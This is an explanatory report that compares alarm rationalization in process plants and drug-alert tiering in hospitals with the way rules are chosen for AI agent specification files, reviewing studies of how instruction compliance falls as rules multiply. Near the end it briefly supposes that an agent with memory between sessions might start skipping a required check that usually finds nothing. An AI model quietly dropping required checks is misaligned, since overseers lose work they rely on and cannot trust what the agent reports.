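# Alarm Rationalization and Alert Tiering as Models for Prioritizing Rules in Agent Specifications

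## Alarms, clinical alerts and agent rules

In alarm rationalization, engineers review the warnings in an industrial control room. For each possible alarm, they ask whether the operator at the control console would have to act, how soon, and what would happen if nobody did. They then either drop the alarm or keep it and assign it a priority, and they record their reasons. Hospitals have a related practice called alert tiering, in which pharmacists and physicians sort the warnings in prescribing software into classes and let only the more serious ones interrupt the prescriber. Both practices exist because people who receive a great many warnings, most of which require no action, stop responding even to the few that matter.

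People who write instructions for AI agents may be facing a version of this problem. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can plan and carry out tasks such as editing files, running programs and sending messages with little supervision. Its agent specification is the set of standing written instructions that apply to every task, such as a system prompt, a file of project rules or a developer's policy document. Adding a rule takes a few seconds. But if each added rule makes the agent slightly less likely to follow the others, authors need a way to decide which rules to include and which to prioritize. Plants and hospitals have made similar decisions about alarms and alerts for decades. How much of their method applies to agent specifications depends on how closely a rule resembles an alarm.

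### What counts as an alarm

The usual definition of an alarm comes from ISA-18.2, an International Society of Automation (ISA) standard for chemical plants, refineries, power stations and similar facilities. *Alarm Management*, an introduction by the consultancy exida, splits the definition into four phrases.

An alarm is an "audible and/or visible means of indicating" something "to the operator". A limit set in the control system is therefore not by itself an alarm, since engineers can use a limit to start an automatic control action or write a line in a log without anyone hearing or seeing anything. A message for a maintenance technician or a manager may be worth sending, but it is not an alarm either. An alarm must indicate a malfunction, a process deviation or some other abnormal condition, so a pump stopping or a valve closing in normal running does not qualify. The condition must also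 be one "requiring a timely response", which exida takes to mean that there is a defined response by which the operator can correct the condition, and that the operator has to make it promptly. Otherwise the condition should not be an alarm.

Most of the alarms that a rationalization removes fail the last words of that definition. A reading can be abnormal, serious and plainly visible to the operator and still fail because the operator can't do anything about it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has published similar principles with two useful differences. HSE includes conditions that need "timely assessment or action", so an operator who investigates a reading and decides to leave the process alone has responded. It also wants alarm levels set early enough for the operator to finish responding before the condition escalates, so an alarm that sounds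 too late is a bad alarm even if it meets the rest of the definition.

Messages that do not meet the definition of an alarm can still be kept. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), a guide by an association of industrial equipment users, covers alerts, events and prompts separately from alarms, and ISA has a 2023 technical report on notifications for maintenance staff, engineers and managers. In a plant, an "alert" ranks below an alarm, but in a hospital it is the warning that interrupts the physician, so this report calls the hospital kind a "clinical alert".

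Three documents govern the practice in plants. The oldest is EEMUA 191, a guide written by users of alarm systems with input from HSE. EEMUA first published it in 1999, revised it in 2007 and 2013, and released the current fourth edition in November 2024. ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), known as ISA-18.2, covers every alarm that reaches the operator through the control system, including those from fire and gas detection and from the separate safety systems that shut equipment down. It sets minimum requirements, while EEMUA 191 gives guidance on good practice.

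The third document, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), is standard IEC 62682 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It is closely related to ISA-18.2. ISA issued the original ISA-18.2 in 2009, IEC published a version in 2014, and ISA based its 2016 revision on the IEC text. IEC published a second edition in December 2022, but ISA had not published a new edition of its own by the middle of 2026. Its catalogue still offered the 2016 edition that April, and the standards news it carried in June announced several new publications but no new ISA-18.2.

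### The explosion at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff had faced what HSE describes as a barrage of alarms in the preceding five hours. HSE still cites the accident to explain why alarm management matters.

HSE's case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists several causes besides excessive alarms. A control valve was shut when the control system showed it as open. The refinery had maintained its plant and instruments poorly, and had modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences. The control panel graphics gave operators no overview of the process. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The excessive number of alarms also made the operators' response less effective.

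In exida's example, a closed valve is a normal condition that deserves no alarm. At Milford Haven, a closed valve was a fault because the screen showed it as open. Whether a condition merits an alarm therefore depends on the state of the plant around it, and cannot be decided from a list of sensors and limits alone. Fewer alarms would not have corrected the false reading, but they might have given the operators more time to notice that the plant was not behaving as the screen implied. A display with a proper overview might have done that just as well. The accident is good evidence that too many alarms can hamper people in an emergency, but it does not show how much better the operators would have done with fewer.

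### A clinical alert from order to override

Suppose a hospital patient takes warfarin, which slows clotting, and a physician orders ibuprofen, which can cause bleeding. The ordering software compares the new drug with the patient's medication list, finds the pair in its table of interactions and shows a warning. The physician can cancel the order, change it, or override the warning, which means proceeding with the order and choosing a reason from a menu. The system keeps a record of the alert, the override and the reason.

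Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied inpatient records from a 326-bed hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. In 2020 the hospital recorded 92,272 drug orders and 7,098 interaction alerts, or about one alert for every thirteen orders. Physicians overrode 6,551 of the alerts (92%). The most common reasons they chose were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (2,168 overrides), that they would adjust the dose as recommended (1,781), and that the patient had already tolerated the combination (1,690). They chose no reason in 854 cases, and in only 13 did they choose the reason that no reasonable alternative existed.

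These reasons suggest that an override doesn't always mean the physician ignored the alert. A physician who promises to monitor the patient as recommended appears to have read the alert and taken its advice, yet the software records an override because the order went ahead. Promises to monitor or to adjust the dose account for three in five of the overrides at Medina. But picking the top reason on the menu is also a quick way to close the alert. Alanazi and colleagues did not study what happened to the patients, so we can't tell from their figures which overrides were considered decisions and which were reflexes.

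High override rates are common elsewhere too. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) is a systematic review of 23 studies, found by searching the literature from 2000 to early 2019. The average override rate in these studies ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. The ranges by alert type were as follows.

| Subject of the alert | Share that prescribers overrode |
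|---|---|
| Allergy to the drug | 46% to 95% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 56.3% to 95.6% |
| Dose | 82% to 96.8% |
| Prescribing for older patients | 2.1% to 87.1% |
| Kidney function | 74.4% to 97.1% |

This wide range reflects differences among the studies as much as among prescribers. The studies covered settings as different as intensive care and outpatient clinics, and counted anywhere from one type of alert to half a dozen. Override rates for a single type of alert can also vary by department. Ahn and colleagues, whose work is among the 23 studies, found that prescribers overrode 94% of interaction alerts in the emergency department and 57% on general wards. The figures are no lower in more recent literature. Alanazi and colleagues give a range of 46% to 98% for interaction alerts, citing Poly and colleagues and a 2022 scoping review by Villa Zapata and colleagues.

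An override rate is a weak measure of harm. Only 5 of the 23 studies looked at adverse drug events, and a prescriber who overrides an alert may be right to do so, which matters when a hospital decides which alerts to switch off. The rates do show that physicians often leave an order unchanged after seeing a warning, even one they must answer before continuing.

### What an agent specification contains

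Agent specifications are easiest to study in coding agents, because many software projects publish theirs along with the code. The file is usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and the agent loads it at the start of every session and keeps it as background while it plans and makes changes. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 of these files from 1,925 repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The files were written for three agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot. To exclude toy projects, they left out those with fewer than five stars, the site's mark of approval.

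The median file is about a page long, with 335.5 words for Codex, 485 for Claude Code and 535 for Copilot. Files generally have one title and six or seven main headings, but they vary widely. The file for a small bioinformatics library has 21 lines in three sections, while the file for a project that develops tools for agents has 329 lines in 74 sections.

Two of the researchers labelled each file in a sample of 332 with every subject it touched on, from a list of 16, and a third settled their disagreements. Testing was the most common subject, appearing in 75.9% of files, followed by implementation details such as coding style (70.8%), software architecture (68.1%), the team's way of working (65.1%) and instructions for building and running the program (63%). Fewer files covered the agent's own role or behaviour (24.1%), security (14.8%) or performance (14.5%).

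Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read the security figure as a gap and a sign that developers use these files to make agents work but set few limits on what the agents produce. That is a fair reading of the files, but a project may have other defences. The team may put its security requirements in a code check, a program that tests or blocks the agent's action whatever the model decides, or it may rely on the general policy that the model's developer trained it to follow. Public rule files are also weak evidence about the system prompts of commercial agents that handle email or payments, where the balance of subjects could be quite different. The percentage counts files with any security instruction, so the share of rules that concern security could be smaller still.

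Much of the text in these files does not state rules. A description of the architecture, for example, gives the agent information it may need but doesn't call for a particular action. Under the alarm definition, such passages belong with the events and notices that plants keep separate from alarms, yet rule files put them in the same document as prohibitions. Developers who want a rule to stand out may use emphasis. In one change that the researchers reproduce, a developer adds a section headed "CRITICAL: Always Write and Run Tests", with the instructions beneath it in bold. The capitals show that the rule has priority, but not what makes a rule critical or what the agent should do when another developer uses the same word for a formatting rule.

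### A signal that arrives and a rule that stands

Under this comparison, specification writers would treat each rule as a plant treats a candidate alarm. They would ask what action the rule calls for and what happens without it, rank it against the other rules, choose how to deliver it, and record the decision so that a successor can reverse it. EEMUA considers much of its alarm guide generic and reports that trainers have already used it in rail, transport and the nuclear industry. In those industries, however, it is still people who respond to the signals. The argument for agents has to combine separate work from alarm standards, hospital studies, and experiments on how language models follow instructions.

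The main obstacle is that an alarm is an event and a rule is a standing text.

| | Plant alarm | Clinical alert | Rule in a rule file |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes it appear | A measurement crosses a limit | A prescriber enters an order | A session begins |
| What detects that it applies | Sensors and control logic | The prescribing software | The model, while it works |
| What the recipient does | Makes the defined response | Changes the order or overrides | Follows the rule or breaks it |
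| What trace remains | An entry in the alarm log | The override and any reason chosen | None, unless someone checks the work |

If a rule forbids editing files generated by another program, the agent has to recognise, in the middle of some other task, that the file it is about to change is a generated one. A plant operator doesn't have to do this, because the alarm sounds only when the condition already holds. An agent that breaks the rule may therefore have failed to notice that it applied, or may have noticed and edited the file anyway. Moving the rule to the top of the specification and putting it in capitals is more likely to fix some of these failures than others. Clinical alerts are closer to the agent's situation in one respect, because the prescriber's intended action triggers them, just as an agent's intended edit makes the rule relevant, but software still detects the condition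 for the prescriber.

Alarm load also differs from rule load. Engineers count alarms per unit of time, and few sound on a quiet day. A rule file is the same length whether the task is to correct a spelling mistake or rebuild a database, and irrelevant rules stay in the model's context throughout. A rule file has no exact counterpart to an alarm flood. The nearest equivalent to suppressing an alarm is leaving a rule out of the text until a task needs it.

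A rule file also doesn't show how often an agent overrides its rules. The hospital in Medina could count 6,551 overrides because its software recorded each one. A model that disregards an instruction leaves no such record, so measuring a rule's compliance, the share of occasions on which the agent follows it when it applies, requires inspecting the finished work or building a test. A code check runs when the agent acts, detects violations itself and can log every action it refuses, so a rule converted into a code check behaves much more like an alarm than the written rule did.

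The usual explanation of alarm fatigue is that people learn, over weeks at the console or on the ward, that most warnings lead to nothing. Another difference, then, is that a coding agent that reads its rule file afresh each session has no such history, unless its developers have given it a memory of earlier sessions. Without that memory, extra rules could weaken the others only within a single session, through the text itself, and high override rates among physicians are not evidence that this happens.

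## How compliance changes as alarms, alerts and rules multiply

The most exact figures for how many signals a person can handle come from industrial plants, though engineering committees based them more on experience than on experiments.

### Alarm-rate limits

Plants commonly aim for an average of one or two alarms per ten minutes for each operator. More than ten in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood, which EEMUA defines as lasting until fewer than five new alarms arrive in a ten-minute period. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, explains the target by assuming that an operator takes about ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and see the reading turn around before being ready for the next alarm. One alarm every ten minutes would then occupy the operator fully, and with two the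 responses would overlap.

In *Alarm Management By the Numbers* (2016), Kim VanCamp writes that the committees based the limits largely on their member companies' practical experience, and that validating the limits will take more research on human performance. VanCamp works in marketing for Emerson, which sells control systems, and votes on the ISA-18.2 committee.

An average alarm rate can be misleading. In the same article, one example plant averages 16.5 alarms per hour, somewhat above the limit of 12, but the rate is 100.7 per hour during floods and only 7.9 per hour the rest of the time. Those figures imply that the plant spends about 9% of its time in flood and receives more than half of its alarms during those periods.

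*How many alarms can an operator handle?* reports two studies that the Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of operating companies and automation vendors, commissioned from Louisiana State University. In one, more than 30 students trained on a pipeline simulator worked at five alarm rates. According to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*, the researchers measured how long the students took to acknowledge an alarm and to start correcting the fault, and how accurately they responded. Control Design's *How to Build a Better Operator* reports that performance stayed flat at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, but that alarms began to queue at 20. In the other study, described in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, pipeline operators worked through six one-hour scenarios at 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes, and queues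 grew markedly only at 30.

These results put the breaking point somewhere above ten alarms in ten minutes, so the flood limit looks reasonable or a little cautious. They don't support the stricter target of one or two, because the students did just as well at ten. But the researchers timed the start of each response, while the target also allows for the minutes afterwards, when the operator waits to see whether the process recovers. The runs also lasted an hour at most, much less than a shift. The result at 30 is the hardest to interpret, because the operators in that study faced fewer top-priority alarms than the students did. Perhaps an operator can cope with 30 alarms if most of them can wait.

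### Alerts per visit and repeated alerts

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two competing explanations of alert fatigue. The first is cognitive overload, in which a clinician has too much work, work that is too complex, or too many uninformative alerts to sort from the informative ones. The second is desensitization, in which a clinician responds less to an alert after seeing it many times. The study used the electronic records of 112 primary-care clinicians from January 2010 to June 2013 and covered both drug alerts and reminders about recommended care.

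Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder in the same visit. It also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated one the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Workload, measured by patients and visits, had no detectable association with how often clinicians accepted alerts. The study also did not find that acceptance of a newly introduced reminder started high and then declined, as would be expected if clinicians were becoming desensitized.

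This was an observational study, so the 30% is not necessarily an effect of the extra reminder. Patients who trigger several reminders tend to be sicker, and a clinician may sensibly put off a routine test when a patient has a more urgent problem. A clinician with a good reason to decline a reminder in March will probably decline it again in June, which would lower acceptance of repeats without any fatigue. Still, the pattern fits overload within the visit better than it fits a slow loss of sensitivity.

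### The odds of following every rule

As the number of rules grows, a model becomes less likely to follow all of them, partly because the probabilities multiply. If a model follows each rule with probability $q$, independently of the others, it follows all $n$ rules with probability $q^n$.

| Compliance with each rule | All of 10 rules | All of 40 rules | All of 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 1.5% | under 0.001% |
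| 95% | 60% | 13% | 0.03% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 85% |

A longer list gives a model more chances to slip, even if its attention stays perfect and the rules don't interfere with one another. Interference would lower $q$ itself. A fall in $q$ caused by adding other rules is called dilution.

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects by giving models up to ten instructions about the form of a text, such as its length or the words it must contain. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) quotes its figures for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model followed a single instruction 94% of the time, but when it had ten, it followed each one 85% of the time. It followed all ten in 21% of its responses, close to the 20% that $0.85^{10}$ gives. If compliance with each instruction had stayed at 94%, the same formula would give 54%. Multiplication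 alone therefore accounts for the fall from 94% to 54%, and dilution for most of the rest.

An average $q$ also hides large differences between rules. Harada and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when given a single instruction, always added a title or avoided commas as asked, but hit a specific character count only 62% of the time. When rates differ, the product uses each rule's own rate, so one rule as hard as the character count limits the chance of a perfect response to at most 62%, however easy the others are.

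Newer models also fail more often as the list of rules grows. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, an unreviewed preprint, Eliav (2026) had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. Five of the rules were always present, including a word count and an exact closing sentence, and the rest named words to include or avoid. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. The other four models did so in at most 2% of essays with 80 rules.

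This decline is steeper than it would be if compliance with each rule stayed constant. Starting from Sonnet 5's 94% at ten rules, the formula gives 77% at 40 rules and 60% at 80. The mix of rules can't explain the gap, because the five structural rules were harder than the rest and made up a smaller share of the longer lists. Either compliance with each rule fell as the list grew, or the rules began to interfere with each other within one short essay.

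A perfect score is a strict standard, and someone who writes a rule file may care more about how often the agent follows each rule, especially if only a few rules would cause serious damage if broken.

### From ten instructions to five hundred

IFScale, a benchmark that Jaroslawicz and colleagues published in 2025, measures compliance with each rule over a much wider range of rule counts. A model must write a business report that includes 10 to 500 specified words, and the score is the share of those words that appear. Liu, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents*, re-scored 5,993 of its responses, from 24 configurations (some models appear twice, with and without extra reasoning). With ten words, compliance was between 0.92 and 1.00 in every configuration. With 500, it ranged from 0.067 for Meta's Llama 4 Scout to 0.689 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra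 reasoning.

Llama 4 Scout included about 34 of the 500 words and Gemini about 345. Gemini missed nearly a third of the words, but it still followed far more instructions than a short list would have contained. All the configurations date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the compliance levels are out of date, but the spread among them suggests that how fast compliance falls depends heavily on the model.

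Kutomanov objects that benchmarks like this one don't isolate the effect of the number of instructions, because the words all have to fit into one coherent report and each extra word makes the writing harder. His alternative uses a meaningless text and rules that each replace one word with another. No rule changes the right answer for another, and a program can check every replacement. From 2,958 requests and 642,430 replacements, Kutomanov estimated that GPT-4o mini can hold about 37 or 38 rules and still make 95% of the replacements correctly, a limit he calls its "instruction capacity".

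The model still makes errors at that capacity. If the rules were independent and each applied once, a model that gets 95% right would follow all 38 only about 14% of the time. GPT-4o mini is also a small model from 2024, so 38 is no guide to current agents. The more useful finding is that compliance fell as the number of rules rose even after Kutomanov had removed conflicts and differences in difficulty, so awkward reports can't fully explain the fall in IFScale.

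### The value of a whole file

Liu and colleagues built a mathematical model of the choice that faces someone who maintains a rule file. Each instruction $i$ has a worth $w_i$, the probability that it is relevant in a session multiplied by the benefit if the agent follows it. An instruction that matters in one session out of five and saves ten minutes is worth two minutes per session. A harmful instruction has a negative worth. The agent follows a relevant instruction with probability $q_i(S)$, which depends on the whole file $S$. Loading the file costs $\kappa$ for each of its $C(S)$ tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The value of the file is then

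$$R(S)=\sum_{i \in S} w_i\,q_i(S)-\kappa\,C(S).$$

The main assumption is that adding an instruction never raises compliance with the others. To get a limit on file size, Liu and colleagues also assume that the agent follows an average of at most $\bar{Q}$ instructions per session, however many the file contains. If the best available instruction is worth $\bar{w}$, the whole file can add at most $\bar{w}\bar{Q}$ in value. A file whose tokens subtract more than that is worse than an empty one. If the tokens for each instruction subtract at least $\kappa c_{\min}$, a file worth loading can hold at most $\bar{w}\bar{Q}/(\kappa c_{\min})$ instructions. This limit does not depend on the number of candidate instructions.

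To see how useful rules can add up to a bad file, suppose every rule is relevant in every session, following it adds 1 to the file's value, and loading it subtracts 0.1. Suppose also that compliance with each rule is $1/(1+n/20)$ in a file of $n$ rules.

| Rules in the file | Compliance with each | Rules followed | Token cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
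| 43 | 0.32 | 13.7 | 4.3 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 18.8 | 30.0 | −11.3 |

Every rule here passes a test on its own, with a net value of 0.85. If an author adds them all for that reason, the file reaches its best size at 43 rules, and beyond 180 it is worse than having no file. The hundredth rule still does some good when the agent follows it, but adding it makes the agent follow the other ninety-nine slightly less often. Liu and colleagues prove that this loss can grow without bound as the supply of individually useful rules grows. They also prove that if compliance did not depend on the rest of the file, it would be best to add every rule with a positive value on its own, as far as the token budget allowed.

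The limit is fairly loose. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the best instruction is useful enough to justify 10,000 tokens and the agent follows three instructions per session, so no file above 30,000 tokens can have a net benefit. The median Claude Code file is far shorter, at 485 words. Their model's assumption of a fixed capacity also may not hold for strong models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was following around 345 instructions at the top of IFScale's range. The model also excludes the way real rules sometimes help each other, as when an example makes a general instruction clearer.

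### A test with 3,200 instructions

To test the model, Liu and colleagues collected 3,200 items from real rule files. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 rewrite 2,560 of them as instructions to use particular words in a reply, so that a program could check compliance. Most of these instructions applied to only one format, such as an email. The researchers left the other 640 items unchanged and did not score them. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 then did 60 writing tasks with files of different sizes as the system prompt, for 2,880 runs each.

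The table shows the average number of relevant instructions each model followed when the files came from the full pool, corrected for words that would have appeared anyway.

| Instructions in the file | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 40 | 3.7 | 12.7 |
| 200 | 5.0 | 23.8 |
| 800 | 3.2 | 15.9 |
| 1,600 | 1.7 | 12.3 |
| 3,200 | 0.6 | 4.0 |

Beyond 200 instructions, both models followed fewer in total, whereas in the invented example above the total only levels off. Liu and colleagues also tracked how many of the relevant instructions from the 40-item file the models followed as the file grew. Sonnet followed 91% of them in the small file and 5% with all 3,200 instructions loaded. Haiku fell from 27% to 5%.

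At the largest size, about 853 of the instructions applied to a single reply of 900 to 1,200 words. No writer could fit that many required words into a sensible text of that length, so compliance may have collapsed partly because the task was impossible. This is much less of a problem at 200 instructions, where about 50 applied. Compliance also depended on which instructions were in the file. Sonnet followed 91% of the relevant instructions in one 40-item file, but only 47% and 55% in two others that came from smaller pools.

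Liu and colleagues also report that the best file size stayed small as the pool grew. When the token penalty for a typical instruction was a tenth of the value of following one, Sonnet's best size was 40, 20 and 40 instructions for pools of 200, 800 and 3,200. This only weakly supports the theoretical limit, because the files took instructions from the pool in random order. A 40-item file was a random sample whatever the size of the pool, so there was little reason for the best size to change. The best size also depends heavily on the penalty. For the largest pool, Sonnet's best size was 200 instructions at half that penalty and five at four times the penalty. An author can't use these results to choose a file length without first deciding how much to penalize each token.

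### No detectable effect from 25 to 500 lines

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code on two software projects. The rule file required the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". A program checked 16,050 functions for the comment. The comment never appeared in the sessions without a rule file, so any compliance came from the rule.

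To test the effect of file length, McMillan kept this rule near the top of the file and varied the amount of text around it, writing extra material on subjects that real files cover. McMillan ran 50 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at each file size.

| Length of the rule file | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| 25 lines | 60.0% |
| 100 lines | 65.2% |
| 250 lines | 67.7% |
| 500 lines | 64.0% |

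The differences were within what chance could produce (p = 0.16) and did not run in the direction that dilution predicts. A further analysis found the data about ten times more consistent with no effect than with the effect McMillan specified for comparison. Moving the rule to other positions in a 250-line file made no detectable difference, and neither did adding a second file that contradicted it. Liu and colleagues cite another study of real configuration files, by Zhang and colleagues, that also found no drop with size.

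McMillan's design had only a 70% chance of detecting a change of ten percentage points due to length, so it could have missed a small effect. But an effect anywhere near as large as those in the word-inclusion experiments should have been obvious. McMillan also tested just one simple rule, and did not measure whether the agent followed anything else in the file.

A short file does not guarantee compliance. Even when the file had only 25 lines, the agent left the comment out of two in five functions. Compliance depended far more on the task than on the file's length. Across Sonnet's sessions on the main project, compliance was 84.4% when the agent built a button and 45.1% when it reorganized a sidebar.

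Some evidence from realistic prompts counts against McMillan. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark built from the instructions of real agent applications, found that performance generally declined as instructions grew longer or contained more constraints. But it compared different prompts, and the longer ones may have set harder tasks. McMillan's comparison is cleaner because the rule and the tasks stayed the same while only the surrounding text grew.

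### Demands on the same piece of work

Liu and colleagues' data make it doubtful that these results differ because dilution begins somewhere beyond 500 lines. In their smallest pool, going from 40 instructions to 200 cut Sonnet 5.5's compliance with the original relevant ones from 55% to 31%. Written one to a line, 200 instructions would fit comfortably in the files that McMillan tested.

A better explanation is that the added lines in the two files differed in how much they required of the agent at once. In the 200-instruction file, about 50 instructions applied to the same reply. In McMillan's 500-line file, most of the added material probably had no bearing on the first line of a function. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that real rule files contain much description and project background, and McMillan modelled the padding on such files. So the longer file gave the agent more to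 read but perhaps little more to do when it had to remember the comment.

Kutomanov's experiment supports this reading. When every word in the text had to be replaced, GPT-4o mini's capacity fell from about 38 rules to 18 or 19. The individual rules were no harder, but more of them applied to each stretch of text.

Rules that apply to the same work can also conflict, even when it is possible to satisfy all of them. In figures that Kutomanov quotes from Harada and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept every line of code within 79 characters in 97% of cases when that was the only rule, but in only 2% when five other style rules also applied. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 99% to 20%. Ordinary dilution could hardly cause such large drops with six rules. More likely, the other rules changed the code in ways that made it harder to keep lines short. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025)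 studied lists of up to ten instructions in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* and likewise concluded that growing tension and conflict between instructions were an important cause of the decline in compliance.

On this view, the number of rules that apply to the same action matters more than the number of lines, which is only a rough proxy for it. A hundred rules spread over a hundred different situations may do less harm than fifteen that all govern how the agent writes a commit message. This is an inference from experiments that also differed in their models, tasks and scoring methods. Testing it would require keeping a file's length fixed while varying how many of its rules applied to the task, which none of these studies did.

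### Habituation and dilution

The IChemE Safety Centre warns that when alarms sound too often during normal operation, operators will stop believing any of them and habitually ignore them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies that examined alerting, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Some linked frequent, unspecific alerts to slower or missing responses, and in some cases nurses had alarms turned off because earlier experience had worn them out. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, some staff described a later stage in which useless alerts no longer tired them because they had stopped relying on the system.

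It is less clear that responses wear down gradually over months. Ancker and colleagues looked for that pattern in newly introduced reminders and didn't find it. Unlike their finding about repeated reminders, their finding about several reminders in one visit doesn't depend on the clinician remembering an earlier visit. It is the closest human parallel to a crowded prompt.

If adding 30 rules makes an agent with no memory of earlier sessions less compliant, the effect appears in the next session, and removing the rules should reverse it just as quickly. An operator who has learned to distrust an alarm console may take longer to trust it again.

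In the evidence on agents, the closest parallel to fatigue is a decline in compliance within a session. In McMillan's data, the odds that a function carried the required comment fell by about 5.6%, on average, with each further function the agent wrote. At that rate, a 75% chance of compliance would drop to about 63% ten functions later. McMillan noticed the pattern during the analysis and had not planned to test it. It also varied a great deal between tasks, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline.

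The timing also doesn't look much like fatigue. In sessions with at least one omission, the first omission typically came at the fourth function. Afterwards the agent still added the comment 55% of the time, so it hadn't dropped the rule altogether. McMillan does not settle on a mechanism. None of these experiments tested an agent that keeps notes between sessions. Such an agent might start to skip a required check that usually finds nothing.

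## Deciding whether a rule is needed at all

Each rule that applies to a task may make the other rules less reliable, so an author's first decision about a rule is whether to include it. Industrial plants make this decision about alarms in a step of rationalization called justification.

### The justification meeting

In justification, a team checks each existing or proposed alarm against the criteria in the alarm philosophy, the document that defines what counts as an alarm at that site. If the alarm meets the criteria, the team records its cause, the consequence of ignoring it, and the operator's action, as ISA's *Alarm Identification and Rationalization* (2016) describes.

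Emerson's *Alarm Rationalization* (2019), a white paper from the control-system supplier, lists who should attend rationalization meetings. The core team is process engineers, a control engineer and preferably two operators from different shifts. Safety, environmental, maintenance and instrument specialists join when the discussion reaches their equipment or permits, and managers attend the opening session to show that the work matters. A facilitator with no responsibility for the part of the plant under review runs the meeting, keeps the discussion within the rules of the alarm philosophy, and lists anything that needs more research for later.

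The team considers deleting a candidate alarm if it fails any of five tests. The condition must be unexpected or unplanned. Something bad must follow if nobody acts. There must be an action that the operator can and must take, with enough time to take it. The operator must need the alarm in the plant's current operating state and be able to understand it. Finally, there must be no other alarm that already signals the same event.

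For Emerson, acknowledging the alarm, watching the control system correct the fault and writing in the logbook do not count as actions, because none of them affects the event.

At an existing plant, the team starts with alarms already in a database, but the IChemE Safety Centre notes that it is often unclear why a particular alarm exists. A new plant has no alarm history, so ISA expects its team to rationalize some alarms again after startup. Hazard reviews can also add many candidate alarms at once. Emerson advises the team to consider measurements without alarms too, because one of them may be a better sign of trouble than the measurement that has one.

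Emerson estimates that the traditional process can occupy two operators, a supervisor, a control engineer and a process engineer for up to eight weeks per process unit, though it sells a faster method and so has a reason to make the traditional one look slow. A sample plan in ISA's *Alarm management questions that everyone asks* budgets for removing or adding some 2,250 alarms, about half of a site's total. This figure is a planning assumption, but it suggests how many changes an experienced planner expects.

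### Candidates for a steam generator

Emerson's paper uses the example of a steam generator that boils water with heat from a hot process stream. One of its alarms warns of a low water level. The details that follow are invented to show how the questions work.

While the generator is running, a low level is abnormal. Suppose that the tubes will run dry in about 15 minutes if nobody acts, and that the operator can start a back-up feedwater pump in three minutes. The low level then has a consequence, and the operator has time to prevent it. The generator also has an alarm for low feedwater flow, which is a common cause of a low level, so the team checks whether the two alarms are duplicates. It keeps both because a leak could drain the generator while the feedwater flow looks normal. When staff have bypassed the generator, a low level doesn't indicate a problem, so the team justifies the alarm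 only for the running state.

Five other candidates fail.

| Candidate | Why it isn't an alarm | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| An operator has switched feedwater pumps | Normal event, no action needed | Event log |
| The level sensor needs calibration | The operator can't do it from the console | Message to maintenance |
| The routine water sample is due | Expected, though the operator must act | Prompt |
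| Pressure will burst a seal within 20 seconds | No time for a person to respond | Interlock, which cuts off the heat automatically |
| A second sensor also reads a low level | The first alarm covers the event | Deletion |

Rockwell Automation, another supplier, sorts signals in a similar way, by whether the condition is abnormal and whether the operator must act. If both are true, the signal is an alarm. An abnormal condition that needs no action becomes an alert, an expected condition that needs action becomes a prompt, and the rest are messages. Under either scheme, most rejected alarms are kept in another form. This probably makes it easier for a team to reject them, since the engineer who wanted the pump change recorded still gets a record.

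### Drug interactions that need not interrupt

Hospitals face the same decision about drug-interaction alerts, usually working from a table that someone else compiled. In *Drug–drug interactions that should be non-interruptive in order to reduce alert fatigue*, Phansalkar, van der Sijs and colleagues (2012) looked for interactions that prescribing software could show without stopping the prescriber. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Study*, a trade-press report, they began with six months of alert logs from an academic medical centre. The logs held 158,794 alerts, nearly 900 a day, for 4,077 pairs of drugs. A very small number of alerts caused much of the interruption.

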